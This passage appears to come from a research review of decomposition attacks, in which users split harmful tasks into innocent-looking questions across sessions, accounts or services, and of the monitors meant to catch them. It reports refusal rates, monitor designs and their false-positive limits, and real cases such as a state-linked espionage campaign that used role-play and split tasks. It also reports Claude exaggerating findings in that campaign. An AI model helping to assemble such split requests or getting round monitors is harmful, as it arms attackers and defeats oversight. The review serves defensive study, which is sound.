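With the record, the AUC of Llama 3 70B rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The AUC of Llama Guard, a much smaller, specially trained model, rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, probably because it is worse at connecting several requests. The comparison slightly favors the record, since a harmful user's record usually contains more evidence than a single request.

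AUC also does not account for how rare harmful requests are. The table shows what share of flags were correct when the researchers set each detector to catch 90 percent of the harmful cases.

| Share of requests that were harmful | Single requests | With the user's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

The record's performance declined far less as harmful requests became rarer, but more than four in five flags were still wrong. (The paper calls this share the "false positive rate", which could suggest that the defence flagged over 80 percent of honest users.) A provider could use such flags to choose which accounts to review. Refusing all further requests from flagged users, as the defence does in the experiment, would shut out several honest people for every adversary it stopped.

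Later monitors look more promising. Pramod and colleagues report an AUC above 0.90 for 12 of the 14 monitoring methods they ran with one newer model, though on different tasks from the earlier evaluations. Stateful defenses also depend on the provider being able to link a person's requests across sessions, an assumption that *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* drops.

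## Partial refusals and questions spread over separate sessions

Opening a new chat for each question, or moving to another service, may be enough to break the link between a person's requests. Liao and colleagues studied this in August 2026 and also counted how often models only partly refuse such questions.

### Eight models and 600 harmful aims

The researchers began with 600 harmful aims, 50 in each of 12 fields such as finance, privacy and computer security. A downloadable model with its refusal training removed split each aim into five neutrally worded questions. The model under test answered each question separately, without seeing the aim or the other questions. The model that wrote the questions then combined the five answers and was instructed to add nothing of its own. Only the answering model changed between runs, so differences in the final texts should come mainly from its answers.

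The researchers tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-Chat, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model gave 3,000 answers, and another language model labelled every answer as a full refusal, a partial refusal or no refusal.

Four model judges then compared the combined texts in pairs, without knowing which model had supplied the answers, and chose the text that would give more practical help towards the aim. One model won a comparison if at least three judges preferred its text. In a second evaluation, four judges scored each text alone. A text that refused got 0. For any other text, the judge rated how convincing (c) and how specific (s) it was, each from 1 to 5, and the score was

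(c + s − 2) / 8.

The table gives the refusal rates and the average score. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Refused fully | Refused in part | Score of combined answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.2% | 11.2% | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 0.95 |
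| Qwen3 8B | 0.7% | 4.5% | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.85 |

If we count full and partial refusals together, GPT-5.2 looks more cautious than DeepSeek, refusing 21 percent of questions compared with 16 percent. But GPT-5.2 fully refused only 54 questions, so at least 546 of the 600 aims had no full refusal among their five answers. DeepSeek fully refused 332 questions, so the number of aims with no full refusal could be as low as 268. Liao and colleagues think DeepSeek's full refusals help explain why its combined texts did comparatively badly when the judges compared them in pairs. *RefusalBench* gives another reason not to rank models by how often they refuse. Kimi K2.6 refused biology prompts more often than any other model in that test, but barely distinguished the dangerous ones from the rest.

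### Whether the partial refusals helped

The table suggests that partial refusals leave usable material, but it doesn't isolate their effect. GPT-5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions without refusing any part of them, and those answers alone might account for its high score.

Among the eight models, those that partly refused more often tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.74), probably because a more capable model is better both at noticing a suspicious question and at answering the others. The rate of full refusals doesn't fully explain the scores. Gemma 3 27B had the second-highest rate of full refusals and still scored about as well as the 12B version, while Qwen3 0.6B refused least and scored lowest.

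The study does not include a direct test, which would replace the partly refused answers with full refusals, combine the answers again and measure how far the score fell.

The scores also leave little room to show differences, because each judge gave the maximum to between 69 and 90 percent of the texts. Even texts built from the answers of Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model, averaged 0.85. Perhaps the judges rewarded confident detail whether or not it was correct, or perhaps the combining model used its own knowledge despite its instructions. Running the procedure with five blank answers would have helped settle this. Brown and colleagues had a baseline of that kind, the weak model working alone, so they could estimate uplift. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much risk the method adds compared with asking directly or in a single conversation.

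The judges also agreed more on some comparisons than on others. When they compared GPT-5.2 with Qwen3 32B, at least three agreed on a winner for 485 of the 600 aims, but all four agreed on only 123. Their overall agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.07). They agreed much more about GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek (a kappa of 0.41). The researchers want experts to review the texts before anyone treats these judgments as evidence of real-world harm.

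### What counts as a partial refusal

The labelling model counted an answer as a partial refusal if it contained a refusal or warning but still gave some useful information relevant to the question. For example, if Maya asks when her cake will arrive and the assistant declines to discuss it but explains how the bakery's deliveries usually work, that answer would probably count.

Other researchers define partial refusals more narrowly. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) calls an answer partial only if it supplies some of what the user specifically requested, and has a separate category for answers that substitute something safer or more general. *ALTSTEER* counts an answer that offers only alternatives as a full refusal. In at least one of GPT-5.2's partial refusals, the model declined the question and described the legitimate version of the task instead, so the 19.2 percent figure would probably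 be lower under either definition. But a substitute can still contain something useful to someone combining answers, so the narrower definitions could miss part of the danger.

A model can also hold back without saying so. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, call this "partial compliance", which means giving general information without actionable details or an explicit refusal. Liao and colleagues would count such an answer as no refusal, so the table doesn't capture everything the models withheld.

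Companies have a commercial reason to prefer partial answers. Zheng and colleagues had 480 people rate 3,840 replies and found that partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The nine models they examined rarely gave partial answers unprompted. The safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues describe has since moved GPT-5 towards them.

### General answers and safer tasks

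A general answer may be unsafe even before anyone combines it with others. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks and gave them to 20 models. For the ambiguous versions, a model grader judged the answers as follows:

| Type of answer | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| General information on the original request | 58% |
| A direct answer to the original request | 52% |
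| A concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 19% |

Surprisingly, general answers did no better than direct ones. This may be partly because models gave general answers to the riskier requests and direct answers to the milder ones. The comparison therefore shows that vagueness is an unreliable safeguard, but not that it makes an answer more dangerous. Changing the task seems to work better, perhaps because answering a different question is less likely to require mentioning the risky mechanism.

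The grader is also a weak point here, because its severity ratings on ambiguous requests differed from people's by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Uppaal and colleagues also tested whether the models had failed to detect the risk. They showed each model the ambiguous requests it had answered unsafely, without its answers, and asked what kind of response was appropriate for each. GPT-5.4 often chose a restricted answer or a refusal, although it had given unsafe detail the first time. Liao and colleagues see the same weakness in partial refusals.

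Models do better with openly harmful requests. In a test of 520 such requests, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found no refusal that contained actionable harmful content. But under its grading instructions, an answer that supplied such content counted as engagement with the request, so a mixed answer may not have counted as a refusal. A neutrally worded fragment of a harmful task is also much harder to recognise than the whole task.

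### Household instructions missing from the training data

In both the Gemma and Qwen families, larger models tended to produce more useful combined texts. However, Hangyu Mei tested three Claude models across separate sessions and found slightly less harm from Opus 4.7, the most capable of them, than from the other two. Models of different sizes can also differ in their training data and safety training, so Liao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to study the effect of size alone.

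They took 100 sets of instructions from WikiHow, a website of practical guides, and had a model break each set into separate facts. They mixed these facts into ordinary web text but left out the instructions. For example, the training text would not include a guide to descaling a kettle, but different parts of it might mention that vinegar dissolves limescale, how long this takes, and that the kettle needs rinsing afterwards.

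The researchers trained models of five widths on this text, where width is the number of values in a model's hidden state. They then measured how much probability each model assigned to the missing instructions, and wider models assigned more. A model can therefore come to assign high probability to a text after training only on the facts behind it. However, the test supplied the correct preceding text at each step, so the result doesn't show that any of the models would have written the instructions unaided.

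Wider models predict most text better, so the experiment needed a control. The paper describes it in two different ways:

- According to the main text, the control was another 100 sets of instructions whose facts were also in the training data. A difference between the two groups could then simply mean that one was easier to predict.
- According to the appendix, the researchers trained separate models, one on the facts behind the tested instructions and the other on facts behind different instructions, and tested both on the same instructions. That would be a much better control, because only the facts differ.

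The advantage over the control grew with width. If the appendix is right, this is good evidence that wider models make more use of scattered facts, but it is weak evidence if the main text is right.

### A limit on the gap

The theory in the same paper compares a real model with an ideal one that reproduces the patterns in its training data exactly. Let R be the probability that the real model's answers, once combined, form a forbidden text, and let R* be the same probability for the ideal model. For k questions,

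|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ / 2),

where Δ is the excess loss, which measures how much worse the real model is than the ideal one at predicting an answer. With five questions and an excess loss of 0.01, the limit is √0.025, or about 0.16. If the ideal model had a risk of 0.30, the real model's risk would be somewhere between 0.14 and 0.46.

If a larger model cuts the excess loss to 0.0025, the limit falls to about 0.08, which puts that model's risk between 0.22 and 0.38. The smaller model's risk might have been 0.46 and the larger one's 0.22, in which case risk fell by about half as the model grew. The theorem limits the gap between real and ideal, but it doesn't prove that risk grows with scale. Liao and colleagues say this too, and add that the danger depends on the training data containing the necessary pieces.

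The limit is also hard to apply to answers of realistic length, because Δ is the total excess loss over the whole answer. If an answer has 50 tokens and the excess loss is 0.01 per token, Δ is 0.5 and the limit for five questions is about 1.12. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so this limit adds no information. Safety training can weaken the limit further, because it deliberately moves the model away from the patterns in its training data by teaching it to refuse.

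### Searching for earlier questions with the same aim

As a defence, Liao and colleagues propose that a provider search its records for earlier questions that might serve the same aim as a new one. A search by topic could miss them. Maya's questions about a free evening, a back room and a cake are on different topics, but she asked all three to find out about the party.

The researchers therefore trained a small search model, IntentAlign-MiniLM, on questions grouped by task, so that it would match questions from the same task. A language model then checks whether the new question and its closest matches together suggest a harmful task.

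They tested the system on 2,005 reworded questions from 334 tasks, half of them harmful and half harmless. On average, the first ten search results included 65 percent of the other questions from the same task. The best general search model, which was more than 25 times as large, found 59 percent. The next table shows how well four judging models did when given each question with five search results.

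| Judging model | Harmful questions caught (recall) | Flags that were correct (precision) | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0% | 85.9% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.1% | 91.3% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.5% | 95.3% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 91.2% | 9.0% |

The largest judging model raised the fewest false alarms but also missed the most harmful questions. Extra context helped every judge. Llama's recall rose from 49.5 percent with one search result to 76.5 percent with five. When the researchers instead gave Llama five questions from the same task, its recall was 77.5 percent, so better searching would help this judge very little. The remaining misses must come from the judge itself, or from harmful tasks that still look innocent when it reads six of their questions together.

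The test inflates precision because 55 percent of its questions came from harmful tasks. If the share in real use were 1 in 1,000, then out of a million questions Llama would catch about 765 of the 1,000 from harmful tasks and wrongly flag about 90,000 others, so fewer than 1 percent of its flags would be correct. The harmless test questions also came in related sets, so ordinary questions might trigger fewer false alarms, but the researchers didn't measure this.

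They did test the search model in a larger collection, by mixing the test questions with 50,000 real ones from a public set of ChatGPT conversations. The top result came from the right task 95.7 percent of the time. This fell to 91.0 percent when they added questions from 24 competing tasks, and to 77.2 percent when they added five close lookalikes from other tasks for each test question.

The lookalikes hurt the results most for harmful questions. With both additions, the five search models ranked a question from the right task first for only 51 to 62 percent of harmful questions, compared with 88 to 96 percent of harmless ones. Liao and colleagues conclude that similarity is the main problem, because the 50,000 unrelated questions had little effect. But a popular chatbot receives far more than 50,000 questions, and a bigger collection will presumably contain more lookalikes, so volume may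 matter too.

A wrong match can also cause the system to refuse an honest user's harmless question because of questions someone else asked. The researchers acknowledge this risk and leave each provider to set its own threshold for acting on a flag.

### Privacy and prevalence

To use this defence, a provider would have to keep people's past questions and search them whenever a new one arrived. Many of those questions would be about health, money or family. Liao and colleagues say that a provider would need rules on consent, storage, access and auditing, and that its records would still have gaps because some people use several accounts or services. They recommend the method for monitoring and for choosing which cases to examine further, but not as a complete defence.

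They also don't know how common these attacks are, because they couldn't see the private conversation logs needed for an estimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that Cisco's security researchers have found criminals using the technique, but a few known cases aren't enough to estimate how often others use it unnoticed.

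## Reported cases of misuse through ordinary-looking requests

Most public information about real misuse comes from the police and the companies that run the models. They report people using ordinary-looking requests for harmful ends, but those people were not always splitting a task to get past a filter, since planning a crime takes many questions anyway. The clearest sign of deliberate splitting is when someone asks for the harmful thing, is refused, and then asks for its parts.

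### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before it exploded. Seven people were hurt. Police reviewed his ChatGPT searches and announced within a week that he had used the chatbot to help plan the attack. According to Fortune (2025), he had asked about explosive targets, ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

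Brown and colleagues use the case to introduce decomposition attacks because, as they describe it, he asked about these subjects instead of asking how to build a bomb. The police evidence fits that description less well. A news story in the AI Incident Database describes police slides in which some of his questions were openly about explosives, so a filter that judged each request separately could have flagged them. These accounts also don't mention him working around a refusal. The case shows someone planning an attack with a chatbot's help, but it is poor evidence that he deliberately split a harmful request into harmless-looking ones.

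The county sheriff called the Las Vegas Cybertruck blast the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped somebody build a particular device. OpenAI said ChatGPT "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and warned against harmful or illegal activities, according to The Star's *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025). Both statements may be true, because public information can still save a planner time once somebody has gathered it, as the judge in the *Progressive* case argued. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time Livelsberger saved.

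### Fraudulent job applications

OpenAI's case study *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes people who used ChatGPT at each stage of getting a remote job under a false identity. They asked for CVs and cover letters tailored to particular vacancies, references from invented colleagues, and answers to interview questions. After apparently being hired, they asked for help with the work itself. Their methods resembled those of a scheme that Microsoft and Google had linked to North Korea, though OpenAI could not determine where these users were.

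Honest applicants make most of these requests every day. A few were more suspicious, such as those for cover stories explaining why an employee avoided video calls or logged in from a country the employer did not allow. OpenAI adds in a second case study, from June, that some operators asked how to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country.

Brown and colleagues also describe this case as one in which the fraudsters split a task into harmless requests. OpenAI does not report that the fraudsters asked directly for help with the fraud, or that they changed their approach after a refusal. A job application already consists of a CV, a letter and an interview, so they had no need to divide it up. On this evidence, they asked many questions because the work ordinarily requires them.

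The model probably helped the operators work faster more than it gave them new abilities, since people can lie on a CV without help. OpenAI could not say how often the fraud succeeded, and in February it estimated that it had seen only a small part of the activity. It found and banned dozens of accounts while investigating such schemes. Using ChatGPT at every step also exposed the operators, because it let OpenAI see the whole process. If they had spread the same requests over several services, each company would have seen less.

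### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes a series of computer break-ins to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The system split each attack into technical tasks and passed them to separate copies of the model without revealing the wider purpose. Anthropic writes that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

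Of the three cases, this one has the best evidence that the operators deliberately split up the work, but they also lied about who they were. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences, and Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting the model to take part. Splitting up work also has an innocent engineering purpose, because several copies of a model can finish a large job sooner than one. The false identity is therefore better evidence of an intention to deceive than the splitting.

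Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 from its sustained activity and spent ten days tracing and banning accounts. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The tools were mostly open-source programs that security testers already use. Claude added labour and speed, but some of its work was wasted because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

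Several outside experts were unconvinced. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card calling the announcement "a marketing stunt". The Stack reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that regulators would crush open-source models. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would give these attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time when other users fare worse. He may have misread the figure, which is the share of the work Claude did, not the share of requests it granted.

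Kevin Beaumont's stronger objection, also reported by Heise, was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are digital traces that other organisations could use to check their own systems for the same intruders. Without them, outsiders had to take the company's word for the intrusions as well as the prompts.

Anthropic's later publications partly address this complaint. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) described the campaign more fully and matched it to 30 techniques in a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They found that dozens of less dangerous users had used a similar range of techniques, and that this group stood out for how it had chained them together. Anthropic has since published indicators for several other operations. But the description of how the operators persuaded Claude is still based on logs that only Anthropic can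 read.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The table sorts six cases from the two companies by whether the company reported deliberate splitting.

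| Case | What the model helped with | Splitting to avoid a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Iran-linked phishing and spyware (Anthropic) | Web pages and pieces of software | Yes |
| Weapons group in northern Yemen (Anthropic) | Guidance software | Yes |
| Purchasing for Russian defence customers (Anthropic) | Price requests, tenders, supplier searches | Not reported |
| Network of dating apps (Anthropic) | Conversation in character | Not reported |
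| Research on venoms and toxins (Anthropic) | Computational design, progress reports | Not reported |
| Posts about American data centres (OpenAI) | Short comments, cartoons, formatting | Not reported |

The Iranian case is the most direct evidence that splitting a harmful task into smaller requests works against a commercial model. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards did less well once the user broke the work into smaller pieces and spread them over later sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the pieces, so it is unknown how much splitting helped.

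OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a similar sequence involving a Russian-speaking developer of malicious software. ChatGPT refused the direct requests, so the developer asked for separate components and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI could not observe the assembly. It found no evidence that the model had provided anything beyond what several public sources already offered.

The group in Yemen hid what its software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the whole aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Claude took the place of human software engineers, a larger contribution than looking up facts, although the group already had hardware and expertise. By the time Anthropic banned the group,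 it had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

In the Russian case, Anthropic found the buyer's requests hard to catch because each looked mundane. But the buyer also had Claude write briefings to a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. One of those briefings would have been enough for a filter to detect the misuse without the rest of the record.

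The dating apps are a different problem, because no exchange revealed the fraud. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the voices of more than 4,700 invented people to at least 25,000 users. Each message was ordinary flirtation or small talk. The harm arose because the studio behind the apps falsely told its customers, outside the conversation, that everyone on the apps was human. Nobody had split a harmful request into harmless parts, and reading the messages together would not necessarily have exposed the lie.

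Anthropic's biological cases may not all be misuse in the usual sense. The company says the users were working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm, although they had got around its rules on which countries may use Claude. Its classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through by design, because Anthropic built it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. In a separate case, a platform for virologists used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, which avoids a filter without dividing the task.

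In the case OpenAI reported, the operators used ChatGPT mainly for writing and image work. They asked for comments blaming data centres for high electricity bills, and for help extracting usernames and formatting spreadsheets. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. The posts drew little or no visible response, so any advantage the operators gained was in the volume of material, not its effect.

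People can also do harmless-looking parts of a hidden project. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America with ChatGPT's help. Local employees produced much of its published work, and OpenAI believes they acted in good faith and did not know who employed them.

### How common such misuse is

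None of these cases came from a random sample. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks stopped and reported by the company since February 2024. It puts "a meaningful share" of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. This supports the idea that ordinary-looking requests are a regular part of misuse, but OpenAI gives no percentage.

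Guru and colleagues analysed the largest published collection, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They rated 33 percent of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56 percent in the second, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They selected accounts with enough detail to classify, and they counted attack techniques, not whether the requests looked harmless or whether anyone had split a task across several requests. The figures therefore can't show how common decomposition is, even among the accounts that Anthropic banned.

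Misuse that is successfully split into innocent-looking requests is also the least likely to appear in such a collection. The Iranian and Russian-speaking operators both made openly malicious requests, which presumably made them easier to notice. Someone who made only innocent-looking requests from the start would leave much less to find, so the known cases may overrepresent careless operators.

Each company also sees only its own service. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that the people OpenAI investigates may use different models at different points in their work. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that by the following year such people would run models on their own computers, where no company could watch them. That has only partly happened, since one Chinese weapons researcher in Anthropic's report used a private model alongside Claude,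 and the other cases from 2026 show that people with reason to avoid commercial models still use them.

Commercial interests may affect which cases the public hears about. WDBO noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it released its September report, and OpenAI, which depends on data centres, chose to publicise a campaign against them. Disclosures can make a company look vigilant, but they can also reveal that its safeguards failed, as several of Anthropic's do. Outside evidence can confirm that an operation took place, but not what anyone asked the model. For instance, Microsoft had independently described a method of theft that appears in one of Anthropic's espionage cases.

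Reported cases show that harmful projects often include requests that look harmless, and that at least a few groups have deliberately split their work to avoid a filter. Nobody has published a rate for either, and the evidence does not support the broader claim by Brown and colleagues that decomposition attacks are "common in practice". The closest thing to a count comes from Anthropic, which searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search included innocent cases because it started with a group of users instead of known offenders. A similar search of randomly chosen accounts, checked by outside reviewers, could produce an estimate of prevalence, though it would still miss work divided among several companies.

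## Monitors that judge requests together, and their dependence on identity

A monitor can connect two requests only if it sees both. Some monitors read one message at a time, and others read a whole conversation. The per-user record in Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses covers everything one account sends, and a few newer systems compare requests from all of a provider's customers.

### Reading a whole conversation

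Anthropic's 2026 classifier reads each answer together with the conversation before it. It shows that a monitor with this fairly narrow view can add little computation and rarely interrupt users. In the final version, described by Cunningham and colleagues, a simple detector reads the model's hidden state as the model writes and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier. The system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and the system added only 3.5 percent as much computation as the older one did.

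However, the new design accounts for less than half of the fall in the refusal rate since 2025. The version of the older design that the researchers tested for this paper refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, compared with 0.05 percent for the new system.

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes monitors for conversations in which a user splits up a harmful task. A language model rereads the conversation as new messages arrive and estimates how likely the requests are to serve a harmful goal. The paper's dataset, DecomposedHarm, contains 4,641 tasks.

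Pramod and colleagues used 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of requests from it in their October 2026 benchmark. A language model acted out each series as an AI agent with tools such as email, and the monitors read the transcripts. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts in total, and most of the others test a different threat, hidden instructions in text that the agent reads.

A monitor that read only the agent's current message missed 22 percent of the harmful conversations at the benchmark's 10 percent cap on false positives, and one that read the whole conversation missed 4 percent. The 22 percent figure is surprisingly low for attacks whose parts are supposed to look harmless. Perhaps many of the parts were suspicious on their own, or the agent's messages repeated enough of the plan to reveal it. If so, attacks whose parts look more innocent would be harder to catch than these results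 suggest.

Pramod and colleagues also measured when the flags came. In each harmful transcript, they marked a window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's goal. The monitor that missed only 4 percent of attacks placed its first flag inside the window 17 percent of the time at best, and the method with the best timing did so about half the time. Most of the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag still stops the attack, but honest users may take the same preparatory steps. In a related test, the agent refused at the first harmful step, so no harm followed, but monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations on most of the models tested.

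Rereading also takes more computation as a conversation grows. In a conversation of 72 messages, a monitor that rereads everything at each new message processes 2,628 messages in total, compared with 72 for one that reads each message once.

### Comparing requests from many accounts

Brown and colleagues built a system to detect attacks spread over many accounts. It groups similar transcripts from different users as they arrive. An ordinary monitor first gives each transcript a suspicion score. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious transcripts, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The system added almost no delay for about 99 percent of traffic.

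The researchers hid attacks on cybersecurity puzzles among ordinary programming and web tasks. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 10 to 1, the system caught 81 to 87 percent of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 percent of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75 percent at a similar error rate. At 100 to 1, the system caught 66 percent and the ordinary monitor caught 55 percent, each with errors in about 1.5 percent of harmless conversations.

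Comparing accounts therefore helped at both scales, but attacks were harder to detect at the larger one. There, the system wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of harmless conversations when set to catch 85 percent of attacks. At a large provider, harmless conversations probably outnumber attacks by far more than 100 to 1.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, describe a monitor that ignores accounts altogether and compares each request with all earlier ones. It converts every request into two lists of numbers. One list captures the literal meaning. The other comes from a model trained, much like Liao and colleagues' search model, to give similar numbers to the parts of one harmful task. The training also keeps harmless requests well away from them. TwinGate then follows three rules:

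1. If the literal meaning nearly matches an earlier request, repeat the earlier decision.
2. Otherwise, if the second list is close enough to that of any earlier request, block the new request.
3. Otherwise, allow it.

The dataset has 3.62 million requests, including the parts of 8,681 harmful tasks and 250,625 harmless ones. The table compares TwinGate's results on tasks that were not in its training data with those of the other monitors.

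| What the monitor sees | Tested by | Attacks caught | Harmless traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | Pramod and colleagues | 78% | Up to 10% of conversations |
| One conversation | Pramod and colleagues | 96% | Up to 10% of conversations |
| One conversation (Chen and colleagues' method) | Pramod and colleagues | 94% | Up to 10% of conversations |
| Similar conversations from all accounts | Brown and colleagues | 66% | 1.5% of conversations |
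| All requests, without accounts | Sun and colleagues | Over 76% | Under 0.2% of requests |

These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. Sun and colleagues also tested a version of Chen and colleagues' monitor, which wrongly flagged more than 10 percent of harmless requests. But they ran it on a stream of requests from unrelated users, while Chen and colleagues had designed it for a single conversation.

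TwinGate's error rate looks much lower than the others partly because it is measured per request. If errors were independent and 0.2 percent of requests were wrongly blocked, a user who sent 50 harmless requests would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one refusal. TwinGate also counts a task as caught if it blocks any one part. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, after the user already had one or two answers.

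The harmless requests were probably too easy as well. Sun and colleagues took them from general collections of programming, writing and chat, and removed any that a guard model classified as unsafe. Harmless requests that sound risky, such as a locksmith asking how locks fail, would have been a harder test.

### Eighty correct flags among ten thousand

All these monitors have to look for something rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are attackers, and a monitor catches 80 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 80 attackers and 9,999 honest users, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct. If π is the share of users who are attackers, r the share of attackers caught and f the share of honest users wrongly flagged, then the share of correct flags is

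πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Catching more attackers would hardly change this. If a monitor caught all 100 but wrongly flagged honest users at the same rate, 99 percent of its flags would still be wrong. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor in the example could wrongly flag only 80 honest users, or about 1 in 12,500.

A provider that blocked everyone flagged would lose 125 honest users for every attacker it stopped. Having staff review each case for ten minutes instead would take about 1,680 hours, or most of a working year for one person. A second automatic check could shorten the list, much as Anthropic's larger classifier clears most of what its simple detector passes on. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, 64 attackers and about 100 honest users would still be flagged. In practice, both checks tend to wrongly flag the same innocent requests,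 so the gain would be smaller.

### Three customers and one set of records

Better monitors can reduce these errors only if the provider's records contain the necessary evidence. In August 2026, Bowen Sun (first author of the TwinGate paper) and four colleagues argued in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that the records may not contain it.

Suppose three people in Maya's office each ask the assistant one question, about the evening, the back room or the cake. In one version of the story they are Maya's friends and tell her the answers over lunch. In the other, each of them has a private reason for asking, and they never discuss it. The assistant has the same records in both versions, with the same questions from the same accounts at the same times, because the lunch took place outside the system. The argument then runs as follows:

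1. A monitor bases its decisions on the records.
2. The records are the same whether or not the three people pool their answers.
3. The monitor therefore makes the same decisions in both versions.
4. If it allows all three questions, Maya learns the secret in the first version. If it blocks one, it wrongly refuses an honest colleague in the second.

In terms of probability,

P(records | pooled) = P(records | not pooled),

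so reading the records gives the provider no reason to change its estimate of how likely pooling is. A more capable monitor has the same difficulty. Whatever it computes from the records, such as a summary or a suspicion score, is also the same in both versions.

The argument proves that such records are possible, but not that most attacks leave them. Real attackers may reuse accounts or reveal their purpose, and in the paper's model, a monitor can use every such clue. Anthropic noticed the 2025 espionage campaign because of its sustained activity. The limit's importance depends on how many attacks leave no such clue, which nobody has measured.

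When there is no clue, a provider can stop the attacker only by refusing honest people too. The cheapest way is to block whichever part of the task the fewest honest users want. If D honest users ask for that part, and the monitor blocks B of them on average, an attacker who makes one attempt succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − B / D.

With 10 honest users, a monitor that blocks an average of one of them still lets the attack succeed 90 percent of the time. To stop the attack completely, it must block all 10.

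A provider can do better if honest users have established accounts and the attacker's account is new, because it can then be stricter with newcomers. In the most favourable arrangement the researchers tried, this rule stopped every attack and blocked only about 0.8 percent of honest requests for the same parts. Most of the advantage disappeared once they allowed repeated attempts, and the rule would also mean treating every new customer as a suspect.

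### Ten policies and two limits

To test the argument, the researchers built 91 programming tasks that commercial models refuse to do when asked directly. Together, the tasks needed 365 separate functions, and the researchers collected 11,393 honest requests for those functions. A policy could block at most 1 percent of these requests and at most 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic.

None of the ten policies, one of which was to do nothing, stopped the attacks within both limits. Three of the other nine let about 94 percent of attacks succeed and still broke the first limit. The table gives some of the other results when the attacker had one attempt.

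| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Honest requests for the same functions blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
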